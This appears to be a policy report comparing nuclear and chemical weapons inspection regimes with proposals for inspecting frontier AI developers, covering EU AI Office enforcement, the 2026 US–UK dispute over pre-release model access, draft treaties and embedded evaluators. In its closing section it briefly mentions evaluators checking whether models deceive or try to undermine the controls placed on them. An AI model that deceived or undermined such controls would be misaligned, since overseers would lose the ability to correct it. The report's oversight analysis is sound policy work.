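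The AI Office can check what companies tell it. It can request documents and further information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must give the evaluators access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include the source code. The Office can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw the model.

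The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Act allows these fines both for breaking the safety rules and for refusing access to a model, so even a company that follows the safety rules has a reason to cooperate.

Companies may fear corrective orders more than fines. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the data-protection company Veeam, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that an order to stop using a system until it is proved compliant could hurt more than a single payment. This is one executive's forecast, but Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 shows how disruptive a government order can be.

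Most of the companies that matter are American or Chinese, and the Commission has no authority to enter a building in California. Its power comes from the European market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This may overstate its power, because the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and it is unclear how far they apply to models used only internally. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Whether the rules cover models before they reach the market matters because the incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

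### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the earlier date seems more likely because the 29th was a Saturday and Mätzler represents AI companies and could follow the process at first hand.

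Reports differ on who received which questions. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent one set, about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, to developers it has not named. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reports instead that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mätzler's description may explain the discrepancy, since he says providers of models with systemic risk received questions beyond the general ones.

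The requests' title also raised doubt about whether companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were headed "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI products, a company may ignore a simple request, though it risks a fine for answering falsely. The rules for general-purpose models allow a fine for failing to comply with a request, so these requests were probably binding despite their title.

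In October 2026 the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request is an early step in an investigation and does not mean that a company has broken the law. The AI Office has shown that it can question dozens of companies at once, including foreign ones, but not what happens if a large developer refuses to let its experts test a model.

The Office has also given itself ways to hear from people other than the developers. Engineers and contractors can report problems and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they suspect its developer of breaking the rules. Like the customer lists in British chemical returns, these complaints give the regulator a source that the developer does not control.

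The AI Office does all this for the EU alone. It does not prepare declarations for an international inspectorate or host foreign inspectors, and the Act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a treaty covered military training runs, Europe would need new law or another office to handle them.

### Powers, independence and outside conclusions

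The three bodies differ most in what they can do to a company.

| | Euratom | ABACC | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report to | The European Commission | Their national authority, which reports to ABACC | The European Commission |
| Access | Places, records and people, with a court order if necessary | Nuclear sites, arranged with national authorities | Documents and the model itself |
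| Strongest measure against a company | Taking away its nuclear material | None of its own | Withdrawing its model from the EU market, or a fine |
| Supervision | The European Commission | Four commissioners, two from each government | The European Commission |
| Outside inspectorate | The IAEA | The IAEA | None |

Euratom is the strongest of the three at on-site inspection, because its inspectors can enter a plant. The AI Office can impose larger fines, but it mostly sees what a company sends it or shows it through remote access. That would not be enough to count the chips in a data centre.

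Euratom's inspectors work for the Commission and do not take orders from the government whose plants they visit. Member governments still have considerable influence over the rules. The Council approves the reporting regulation and must vote unanimously to change the treaty's inspection procedures. The Commission has also promised to consult member states before it amends its guidelines for applying the regulation (Council of the EU, 2025). A government can therefore help weaken the rules for everyone, but would find it much harder to call off an inspection of one favoured company.

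The AI Office has the same protection from national governments, but the Commission has its own interests. It wants a successful European AI industry and has to manage trade relations with the United States. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the new powers could worsen an already tense relationship with large American companies. A commissioner under pressure in a trade dispute might delay an evaluation even if no member government had asked for a delay.

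ABACC is independent of the Argentine and Brazilian governments only because each watches the other. An Argentine inspector in Brazil has no reason to please the Brazilian authorities, but he has a reason to please the Argentine ones, because he has a job to return to in Argentina. If both governments wanted to hide the same problem, the agency's commission could do little to stop them.

Both nuclear agreements deal with that risk by having the IAEA reach its own conclusions. An AI inspectorate could use the same arrangement with the EU. The AI Office might test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, while the inspectorate verifies the model's identity, chooses some of the test questions and receives a tamper-proof record of the answers. Without an agreement on shared evidence, a developer could face near-identical tests from the EU, its own government and the inspectorate, much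 as European fuel factories once had two sets of inspectors.

### A model for rivals and a model for a bloc

Euratom's system would be very difficult to copy outside an integrated bloc, because it depends on a court that all members obey, rules that apply without separate votes in each parliament, and governments that let another body's officials question their companies. Ozga (2001), a doctoral thesis on nuclear control, finds that states negotiating regional systems repeatedly dropped useful controls to protect their sovereignty. Even Euratom's founders, who were willing to give up a great deal of sovereignty, exempted military material from its controls.

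For EU members, an AI treaty could reasonably make the AI Office the main channel to the inspectorate. The Office already collects information from developers, and most of the 27 governments would struggle to hire enough specialists. The EU would need a new law to let the Office share confidential company data with the inspectorate and to give inspectors access to data centres. A few members might also keep national teams, as Finland does for nuclear material.

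The AI Office could not play that role for American or Chinese companies at home. Euratom inspects plants on its members' territory, but most frontier developers train their models outside the EU. A treaty would have to say whether the EU or the developer's own government reports a model that an American company trains in Texas and sells in Europe. If both report it, the inspectorate can compare the two reports, provided both use the same counting rules.

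Rivals such as the United States and China could not set up a common court, but they could in principle exchange inspectors. ABACC shows that rivals can do this without giving up control of their own companies. Each side's experts have a strong reason to inspect carefully, and neither side has to trust a distant official. But the exchange has to be roughly equal. Argentina and Brazil had similar nuclear programmes and much the same to lose, while a country well ahead in AI might see mutual inspection as a way for its competitor to catch up.

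The Resende dispute suggests how serious that objection would be. Brazil could hide its centrifuges behind panels and still let inspectors measure the uranium, because the secret and the evidence were in different places. In AI, the secret and the evidence can be in the same file, since a training log that proves a run stayed below a limit may also reveal how the developer trained the model. Rival inspectors could count chips and check seals without learning much of value. Reading logs or testing models would be better left to inspectors from countries with no frontier developer, or to equipment that releases only an agreed result.

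Mutual inspection would also leave other countries with a reason to want an inspectorate of their own. Two leading AI powers might both decide to ignore a breach, and the government of Kenya or Indonesia would have no way of knowing. Under the four-party agreement, the IAEA gave other countries their own source of evidence on Argentina and Brazil, which accepted the IAEA's role within months of creating ABACC.

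## Can a national authority shield companies or programmes from inspection?

From 2013 until its government fell in December 2024, Syria hid part of its chemical weapons programme from inspectors, and it had a National Authority throughout. The OPCW realised early that Syria's declaration was wrong, but its inspectors found hidden bombs and rockets only after the government fell.

Shielding means using a national authority's position to keep inspectors from something relevant to compliance. There is no evidence of this for AI, because there are no treaty inspections to obstruct. The closest case came in September 2026, when the US government asked two AI companies to withhold new models from British testers.

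### How an authority can keep things from inspectors

The officials who deal with inspectors also control much of what the inspectors learn. A government can use its control over declarations, briefings, routes and interviews to hide something without openly refusing an inspection. Leaving a site out of the declaration works best, because inspectors then have no routine reason to visit it.

Sometimes the authority doesn't know what is being hidden either. An army that is hiding a weapons store may not tell the foreign ministry official who signs the declaration. The inspectors receive the same false declaration whether or not the official knows, but an honest official may help them once they point out the problem.

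The best-documented cases of shielding involve governments' own weapons programmes. A government might also protect a private company to save jobs or exports, or to avoid embarrassment. There is little public evidence of this under the CWC, but that is weak reassurance, because the OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential.

### What Syria declared

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government had to set up a National Authority and declare all its chemical weapons. The Authority, headed by deputy foreign minister Faisal Mekdad, answered the inspectors' questions on behalf of a government whose air force went on using chemical weapons.

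Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Other countries helped to remove and destroy them. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Anyone who trusted the declaration would have concluded that Syria had disarmed.

The OPCW did not trust it, and from 2014 a team of OPCW specialists questioned Syrian officials about gaps and contradictions. The team listed 26 outstanding issues, of which only seven had been resolved by February 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified warfare agents and munitions.

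Outsiders could follow only part of this argument. In July 2016 the OPCW's head sent the UN Security Council a report on his talks with Syria, but it was a redacted version of a "Highly Protected" paper for member states (Üzümcü, 2016, *Progress in the elimination of the Syrian chemical weapons programme*). Syria also slowed the talks. From 2021 it refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts, which delayed the next full round by more than two years.

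### What inspectors detected anyway

The attacks themselves gave inspectors evidence outside the control of Syria's National Authority. In 2018 the CWC's members created a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in two of them, and chlorine on a hospital in the third. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Assad's government did not cooperate with the team.

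In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council concluded that Syria could not have declared and destroyed its whole chemical weapons programme in 2014, because it had used sarin in attacks in 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks, and to resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states took away its right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation.

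That was a mild penalty for using nerve agents, but the OPCW had few stronger ones of its own. It depends largely on the Security Council and individual governments for enforcement, and Russia supported Syria in the Council. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) reports that stricter measures against Syria failed in the Council, where Russia has a veto.

By 2021, Syria's shielding had therefore failed to stop other governments from learning that its declaration was false and which armed service had carried out the attacks. But the inspectors still could not say where the remaining weapons were, so nobody could destroy them.

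### What turned up after Assad

Syria's new government gave inspectors access to sites, documents and people they had been unable to reach. By May 2026 the OPCW had information that more than 100 locations might have been involved in chemical weapons work, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. Its teams had visited more than 20 of them. They found chemical warfare agents in buried barrels, one in August 2025 and a second in January 2026.

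In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The bombs were the same type as those dropped on the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets matched those used at Ghouta, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026).

Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026. Its foreign minister, Asaad Al-Shaibani, said the government had added one production facility, two storage facilities and munitions that Assad's government had concealed. The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, and in August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

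Syria's case is still open. As Abdulghany notes, 19 of the 26 issues remained unresolved on 29 June, and member states had to create a special procedure to restore Syria's rights before it had met the original conditions. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the members' annual conference that in early November an OPCW team had identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons. Al-Shaibani blames the slow progress on land mines, damaged sites, and records that the old government hid or destroyed.

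When the Security Council discussed the finds, Britain's delegate called them further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world. Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly, according to Eurasia Review's *Syria*. The new government has a reason to blame its predecessor, but the physical evidence fits what OPCW investigators had concluded years earlier without that government's help.

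### The missing cylinders

A cooperative National Authority can fail inspectors too. In August 2025 former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW that a site near Aleppo held 75 undeclared gas cylinders, which might count as chemical weapons. The OPCW began planning a visit with the Syrian authorities, and on 10 December it reminded them in writing to leave suspected sites untouched.

Inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026 with officials from the new National Authority. The cylinders were gone, and the officials said they did not know where they were. More than a dozen large containers for storing chemical precursors were empty. A day later the Syrian authorities said that somebody had removed the cylinders on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors saw pieces at the scrapyard that might have come from gas cylinders. The army opened an investigation.

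There is no proof that anyone in the government meant to deceive the OPCW, and scrap dealers may simply have wanted the metal. But in the five months after the inspectors heard about the cylinders, the National Authority either could not protect the site or did not try hard enough, and the evidence was lost.

### Iraq in the 1990s

Iraq had used a similar office, its National Monitoring Directorate, against inspectors who had much stronger powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM dealt with the Directorate, whose officials accompanied inspectors to sites and handled Iraq's declarations.

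Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. UNSCOM found evidence to the contrary in foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had bought far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The following month Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over boxes of documents that it said he had hidden on his farm.

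Iraq's concealment also harmed Iraq later. By 2003 it no longer had stockpiles of these weapons, but after so many false declarations it found it very hard to convince anyone.

### Limits written into American law

Section 307 of the 1998 US Act that implements the CWC lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the country, whether a commercial plant or a military base, if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The president needs only to decide that a threat is possible.

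The United States also bars samples collected on its territory from going to foreign laboratories, a condition the Senate set when it approved the treaty in 1997. The OPCW's Director-General chooses which designated laboratories test samples off site, but can choose only American ones for these samples. American laboratories that have held the designation include an Army centre at Edgewood in Maryland and Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons for the Energy Department. If inspectors suspected the Army of making a nerve agent, an Army laboratory might therefore test the samples.

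There is no public record of a president using section 307. It would matter most in a challenge inspection, and no member state is known to have requested one since the treaty came into force.

Supporters of these limits say they protect legitimate secrets. A sample from a defence plant might reveal the recipe for a missile propellant, and an inspector might report to a hostile government. These fears are reasonable, but managed access already deals with most of them. The Executive Council also has 12 hours to vote, by a three-quarters majority, to stop a frivolous challenge inspection.

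The treaty does not let a state refuse a challenge inspection altogether, so a president who used section 307 would probably violate the treaty. Critics have also pointed out that other governments could pass the same exception. If Assad had refused an inspection on grounds of national security, the United States would have found it awkward to object.

The United States' additional protocol with the IAEA, which gives the agency wider access to civil nuclear sites, lets the country exclude activities of direct national security significance. This exception is in the agreement itself, so the IAEA at least accepted it before inspections began. An AI treaty will probably need a similar exception, and it would be better for the negotiators to agree on one than for each parliament to write its own afterwards.

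### The dispute over unreleased models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has no legal right to see them. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the technology department, told Parliament that AISI evaluated models "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It had tested more than 30 models by then. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

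The US government was tightening its control over the same models that month. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an export control order on 12 June that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. In August, US senators asked the administration what process and standards it used to restrict access to a model (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026).

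Also in August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but had not published it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked President Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to new models.

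On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model. Some in Britain feared that reviews of frontier AI would become "the sole province of Washington", in the words of Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

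Politico then reported, in the week of 21 September, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard. The two companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

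LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the American request, whereas Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. A senior US official told Politico that the request followed American policy for every new frontier model, but it is not entirely clear when that policy began. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which would be consistent with the official's statement if American officials had reviewed Astra first.

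The US government changed its mind within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change and confirmed it in a speech the next day. The White House did not immediately comment. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said he was very confident that AISI could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported.

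### How far the comparison holds

The American request was not shielding in the strict sense, because no treaty gave AISI a right to the models and nobody accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking an international rule. Britain was asking an ally's companies for voluntary access, and the ally asked them to delay it. In the same month, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, so it was not avoiding all outside scrutiny.

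The stated reason was security, but reports differ on what that meant. Bloomberg reported that the White House wanted to make sure the models were secure before sharing them. Mint, following Politico, reported that officials wanted time to protect American computer systems first. The second reason makes good sense for models that are good at hacking. In two British government pilots, officials used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. A government that sees a model early can repair such weaknesses before others learn to exploit them.

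But the official quoted by Politico also gave a simpler explanation, "because they're American companies". The Financial Times reported that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" in the American industry. The request would have been the same whether the motive was security or protectionism, and AISI had no way to tell which it was. An inspectorate would often face the same difficulty, because a government that shields a company can nearly always find a security reason for doing so.

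The episode suggests that a government can influence a developer with just a request. The White House made one, apparently without a published order, and Anthropic appears to have complied. The company told customers that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible. A company that depends on its government for export permission has good reason to agree to such requests. If a treaty gave inspectors access only through the US government, it could put the same quiet pressure on a developer to answer inspectors slowly or show them less.

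A treaty would still strengthen Britain's position. AISI could only tell Parliament that it had not seen Mythos 5.1. Treaty inspectors could record a refusal as a possible breach, and the United States would have to explain it to the other members. Delay would remain a problem. Almost six weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement, long enough for both companies to launch further models.

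It also matters whether anyone can check the reviews that take place in the meantime. By November 2026, the American centre that tests AI models had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. Two former officials described this arrangement anonymously. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. If a centre like this became the national authority, inspectors would want to know whether the government had influenced its conclusions.

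### Why governments might protect AI programmes

The most obvious motive for shielding a company or programme from inspection is military use. If an army uses a commercial model to plan its operations, an inspector who discovers how to trick that model has also discovered how to trick the army's planning system. The government would then have a serious reason to keep foreign testers away, even if the model fully complied with the treaty. It could also misuse that reason by giving a civilian training run a small military purpose and calling the whole run secret.

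An exception for military systems could remove the most capable AI models from inspection altogether, because the same model can be used for customer service and intelligence work. Chemical weapons inspectors rarely face such a complete overlap between civilian and military work. A plant that makes ink ingredients, for example, does not usually do military work as well.

A government that buys AI services has a further conflict of interest. If inspectors found a model dangerous and the treaty required its withdrawal, ministries that relied on it would lose it too. The officials hosting the inspection might work for one of those ministries, or need its support for next year's budget.

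Governments also invest in the industry. Britain has presented its AI institute as a neutral tester, but it is putting £500 million directly into British AI companies through a sovereign AI fund. A bad inspection report could therefore reduce the value of the government's own investments. Other countries would notice this conflict of interest, though it does not mean that British officials would hide a breach.

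Industrial rivalry makes even honest inspections risky for the company being inspected, and it led Brazil to cover its centrifuges at Resende. Some of what a company wants to hide will be ordinary trade secrets, so a national authority can protect them in good faith and still leave inspectors unable to answer their question.

Hidden AI work might also leave less evidence than hidden chemical work, because logs are easier to erase than chemical traces. But people still remember what they worked on, and former weapons experts told the OPCW about the cylinders near Aleppo. Engineers could likewise tell an AI inspectorate about hidden work if they felt safe enough to talk.

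Governments do not always want to protect their AI companies, as the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. Unlike Syria's weapons programme, which belonged to the state, most frontier models belong to private companies, which may keep things from their own governments. A government worried about losing control of a dangerous system may want inspectors to find out what a developer has not told it, so its national authority could side with the inspectorate.

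The risk is greatest when a powerful government and its leading company want to hide the same thing. Syria needed Russia's veto to protect it in the Security Council, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, have their own vetoes.

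## Should international inspectors go to AI companies directly or through governments?

An AI inspectorate would have to do most of its work through governments, because only a state can compel a company to admit inspectors. Inspectors would also need a few rights of their own, such as receiving records directly from data centres and talking to employees in private, to make it harder for governments to shield companies.

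### Five ways into a company

The options differ mainly in how much control they leave to the company's own government:

- States inspect each other, as Argentina and Brazil do through ABACC.
- An international body certifies states, and each state regulates its own companies.
- International inspectors visit companies with a national escort team, as they do under the CWC.
- International inspectors hold their own right of entry, as Euratom's do.
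- Companies admit outside evaluators by contract, with no state involved.

Certification and escorted visits are forms of routed access, in which inspectors reach a company only through its government. With direct access, inspectors have their own right to a company's data, staff or premises. A contract can give evaluators much the same access, but the company can withdraw that access.

Even states that distrust each other have agreed to very close inspection. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned a class of nuclear missiles. Thirty American inspectors then lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private company,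 because the American government had signed the treaty.

### What sixty years of treaties can tell us

In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days working with data from the database of arms control agreements kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. *Who Watches?*, by one team (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), looked at who does the inspecting.

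The data cover 99 verification mechanisms, which are provisions for checking compliance, from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Each entry records who inspects, whether the agreement is bilateral or multilateral, the purpose of the check (labelled initial, updated, challenged or completed), and whether inspectors can see a whole area or only particular items. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements containing these mechanisms, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33.

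| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The member states themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An international body | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |
| Total mechanisms | 61 | 38 |

Ten of the 18 multilateral mechanisms in the second row use a body that the treaty created, and eight use one that already existed. Using a shared body makes practical sense because two countries can easily exchange inspectors, but a hundred countries would form 4,950 pairs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

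International bodies run only about a fifth of the mechanisms but account for nine of the 13 challenge verifications. They tend to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other look more closely at particular items. International bodies also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate that states do.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" for AI while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. This doesn't follow from the counts, though it may be sensible. The bilateral agreements in the database are between two states, and the data do not cover states regulating companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the same data to argue for a new international inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. They think bilateral exchanges would be insufficient for AI.

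The counts also give a provision that inspectors use every week the same weight as one that nobody has ever used, such as the CWC's challenge inspections, which have been available since 1997. A few long, detailed treaties may supply many of the 99 entries, and the entries don't record whether the inspectors caught anyone. Most importantly for AI, the category "international body" does not distinguish inspectors who need a government escort from those who can enter a company on their own authority.

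### Certify the country and leave the company to its regulator

The most detailed proposal for giving international inspectors access through governments, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), would keep them out of most companies. It proposes an International AI Organization to certify states that have adopted the international standards in their own law and shown that they can enforce them.

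A developer in a certified state would need a licence from its national regulator before training a large model, and would have to tell the regulator what data and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside party would assess the risks, and the regulator would check that the run took place on the hardware the developer named. The suggested threshold is 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers and large data centres would also need licences of their own, and data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

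The organisation would have no police and could not issue fines, so certified states would enforce its rules by refusing to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort, so governments tend to leave it to each other. Under this rule, the bans would apply automatically, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid imposing them.

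Trager and colleagues give three main reasons for keeping inspections national. The home regulator acts as a "firewall", so officials from other countries do not learn how the leading developers build their models. National officials can also react faster than a body that has to refer violations to the UN Security Council, where politics can interfere. Finally, the IAEA is a weaker precedent than it looks, because under the Non-Proliferation Treaty it verifies the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to start with the most powerful states.

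The trade penalty would be least credible against those same states. If the United States protected one developer but otherwise enforced its laws well, the organisation would have to decide whether to withdraw certification from the whole country. Doing so would cut off its other members from many of the AI products they most wanted. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version of the scheme could collapse if a few key markets left.

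Under the proposal, a state could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly, which would spare a small country the cost of building a regulator. But the home state would still impose any penalties, and the governments most likely to ask for this are those with no frontier developer to protect. Other states could make direct monitoring a condition of trade, though Trager and colleagues expect that to be controversial.

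### A network of institutes or a central agency

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes, or other public bodies, would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would test each model during and after training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, development would have to stop. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and its members would have to include the United States and China.

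The proposal's summary gives the network authority to pause development, but the detailed recommendations leave states to carry out the pause. The network could therefore agree that a model was too dangerous and still depend on one government to act. Scholefield and colleagues also expect that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so institutes would have to accept each other's results. If only the American institute could look inside an American model, the network would add little independence. The dispute over Britain's access in September 2026 shows that a government can easily narrow such cooperation when no treaty protects it.

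Scholefield and colleagues see a possible role for an international body in on-site inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. A published draft treaty centers on such a body, an International Superintelligence Agency, which would have divisions for tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. Like the OPCW, it would have a conference of all members, an executive council and a technical secretariat.

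The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the agency's 15-member council, but only one vote each. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. If delay created a security risk, the head of the agency could change some technical limits immediately, which would be far faster than amending 193 national laws. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

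However, the draft is weaker than the CWC on challenge inspections. The proposed agency would need a majority vote in favour of an inspection, or eight votes if all 15 council members took part. A chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council votes to stop it, so 11 members can ensure it proceeds by not voting against it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing should automatically trigger an inspection. Inspectors would then not have to wait for an accusation, which governments hesitate to make against a state that has a powerful ally. The trigger would be difficult to set. If it were too sensitive, inspectors would spend their time on data centres that were following the rules, and governments would soon ask for exceptions.

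### What became of the September pledges

While governments discussed treaties, AI companies began giving outsiders access by contract. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company (Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

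On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This was a weaker promise, since an outside auditor can check a company with far less access than an employee has.

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture to assess it. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, on 15 October 2026, that it had started giving employee-like access to a team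 from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, which should help outsiders judge how close its access comes to an employee's.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

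Apollo Research has published the most about its terms of access. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The access covers agreed questions, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

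OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. The AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

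*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), quoting Apollo, explains that Apollo's assessors cannot publish what they learn from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OPCW inspectors also report what they were not allowed to see, but their report can lead the OPCW's council to question a government, whereas Apollo can only tell the public.

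Employees also have reason to be careful. In October, before these agreements, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an evaluator who relies on volunteers will learn less from frightened staff.

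Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few people and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that it has such ties and shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Mowshowitz is more positive about OpenAI's programme. He welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but thinks the terms fall well short of what Altman promised.

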